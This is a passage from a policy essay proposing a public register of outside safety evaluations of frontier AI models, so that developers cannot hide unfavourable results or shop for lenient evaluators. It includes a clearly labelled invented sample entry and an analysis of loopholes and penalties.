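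A narrower duty could apply only to developers that advertise outside testing. A developer that told customers about one evaluation of biological risk would have to disclose every other outside evaluation of the same risk. The SEC's 2009 proposal on credit ratings worked in much the same way. The rule would stop a developer from hiring three evaluators and citing only the one that found nothing. It would not discourage a first test, because a developer with a bad result could still stay silent.

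These options can be combined. A law could require an outside evaluation before each major release and require its main findings to be published, with full details going to the regulator. Developers could not avoid disclosure by skipping the evaluation, because it would be mandatory. Any additional voluntary tests could appear on a public list, with a short statement from the developer and the evaluator. Listing them would discourage some voluntary testing, but the required evaluation would limit the harm.

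### Proposals against shopping for auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement that would guarantee every auditor a minimum of independence, access and freedom to report. A developer that disliked one auditor's demands would then gain less by approaching another, because the second would make the same demands. It could still choose the auditor it expected to be more lenient.

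They also suggest an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, and a public "assurance tracker" showing each company's policies, the rules that apply to it, its lead auditor and the latest audit conclusions. As they describe it, the tracker has no entry for an auditor that the company approached and rejected, or for an audit that ended early. But they argue that readers need to know who carried out an assessment, when, why and how, even though the details of its scope may often need to stay private. A list of engagements would supply much of this information.

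They also propose that if a company refuses to give its auditor information without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. They expect audits at their second level to be able to detect a company that publishes only its favourable evaluation results. An auditor at that level could check a register against the company's payments and its records of who had access to each model.

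*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) contains a useful model for evaluations that don't go ahead. It proposes audits of whether people understand the research that AI systems do for them. An auditor who decides not to hold an audit must write a short report that summarises the evidence and gives the reason. The auditor makes no judgement in the report and can't use it to demand changes, which makes it easier to write candidly.

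In October 2026, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions, according to Reuters. These changes would improve evaluators' published reports, but readers would still need a list of evaluations to notice that a report was missing.

### A sample register entry

The following entry is an illustration. The companies, the model and the events are invented, and no law currently requires such a record.

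| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Larkfield Biosecurity |
| Date opened | 1 March 2027 |
| Model version | Test version 7 of Model M, which the developer released on 5 April 2027 |
| Scope | Whether the model helps a non-expert to make a dangerous pathogen |
| Access | Version without safeguards, for 6 of the 15 agreed business days |
| Date closed | 15 March 2027 |
| Reason for closing | The developer ended access after replacing the test version |
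| Report status | No report; the regulator has the evaluator's notes |
| Developer's response | "Further training corrected the behaviour that Larkfield saw. Our own staff confirmed this." |
| Evaluator's statement | "We finished two of five tests. One result concerned us, and we could not complete our checks. We have not tested the released model." |

Without this entry, the developer might say in its system card only that outside experts helped test for biological risks. The entry shows that the experts stopped early with an unresolved concern, and that the evidence for the repair comes only from the developer. It doesn't reveal which tests Larkfield ran or how the model responded, and it doesn't prove that the developer did anything wrong, since the developer may have had good reasons to replace the test version.

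The developer and the evaluator would each notify the regulator within five business days of the start of an engagement, so neither could hide it alone. Each would choose the reason for closing the engagement from a fixed list, and they could give different reasons if they disagreed. The developer could ask the regulator to remove dangerous or secret details from the evaluator's statement, but the entry would show that details had been removed.

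The entry would become public when the developer released the model, or six months after the engagement closed if that came first. The six-month limit would cover models the developer never released. The register would keep every earlier version of an entry, as the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov does, so that readers could see if someone had changed the scope or the reason for closing.

### Ways around the register

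A developer might relabel a test as consulting, so the register should define an engagement by the work done. If an outsider tests an unreleased model for a listed risk, or interprets confidential results from such a test, the developer must register the engagement, whatever the contract calls it. An expert who only writes questions for the developer's staff would not need an entry, but the developer would have to add one if its staff later asked the expert what the answers meant.

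The rule would be harder to apply if the developer hired the evaluator through a law firm, because the developer could claim that the findings were part of confidential legal advice. Even METR's employee-level access at Anthropic excludes legally privileged information. In the United States, privilege generally protects communications with lawyers rather than the facts behind them, so a law could probably require the evaluator's name, the dates and the risk. A court might have to decide whether the findings were privileged. If they were, the report status would be "withheld as privileged".

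An evaluation would be registered even if the evaluator reported its findings orally, because an entry opens when the evaluator gets access. If Larkfield delivered its conclusions by phone, the entry would still show an engagement that produced no report. The evaluator would also have to mention any serious finding in its statement, no matter how it had told the developer. But an evaluator that wanted more work could still keep the statement vague.

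The register should include pilots of any length. If short tests were exempt, a developer could give three evaluators two days each and continue with the one that found least, without disclosing the other two pilots. To limit the paperwork, the entry for a pilot could list only the evaluator, the dates, the risk tested and whether the work continued.

A developer could still interview several evaluators, without giving them access, and choose the one that seemed most lenient. To reveal this, the register could list every evaluator the developer had asked for a written proposal. But many of these negotiations would fail over price or timing, and readers might mistake them for signs that the developer was shopping for a lenient evaluator. This gap may be worth leaving open, because the rejected evaluators would not have tested anything.

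The largest gap in a register of outside tests is that developers could avoid it by using in-house staff. They already run most of the evaluations in their system cards, and the register would give them a reason to run more. They could also employ an outside expert for three weeks so that the expert's test counted as internal. The register could treat anyone hired mainly for one evaluation as an outsider, but it couldn't cover permanent staff without becoming a register of all internal testing.

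A developer could therefore test a model privately until it expected a clean result, and only then call in an outside evaluator. This is partly desirable, because the developer can fix faults first. But the developer might instead learn to pass the outside test without removing the hazard, or never call in an evaluator at all. Requiring an outside evaluation with questions the developer had not seen would address both problems better than a wider register.

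A developer could also break the rule. In the invented market, a developer that hid a bad result and passed for untested would gain $70 million. If it had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $700 million to outweigh that gain, leaving aside the damage to its reputation. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Requiring the evaluator to file too and letting an auditor check the developer's records would make detection more likely, so a lower fine could be enough.
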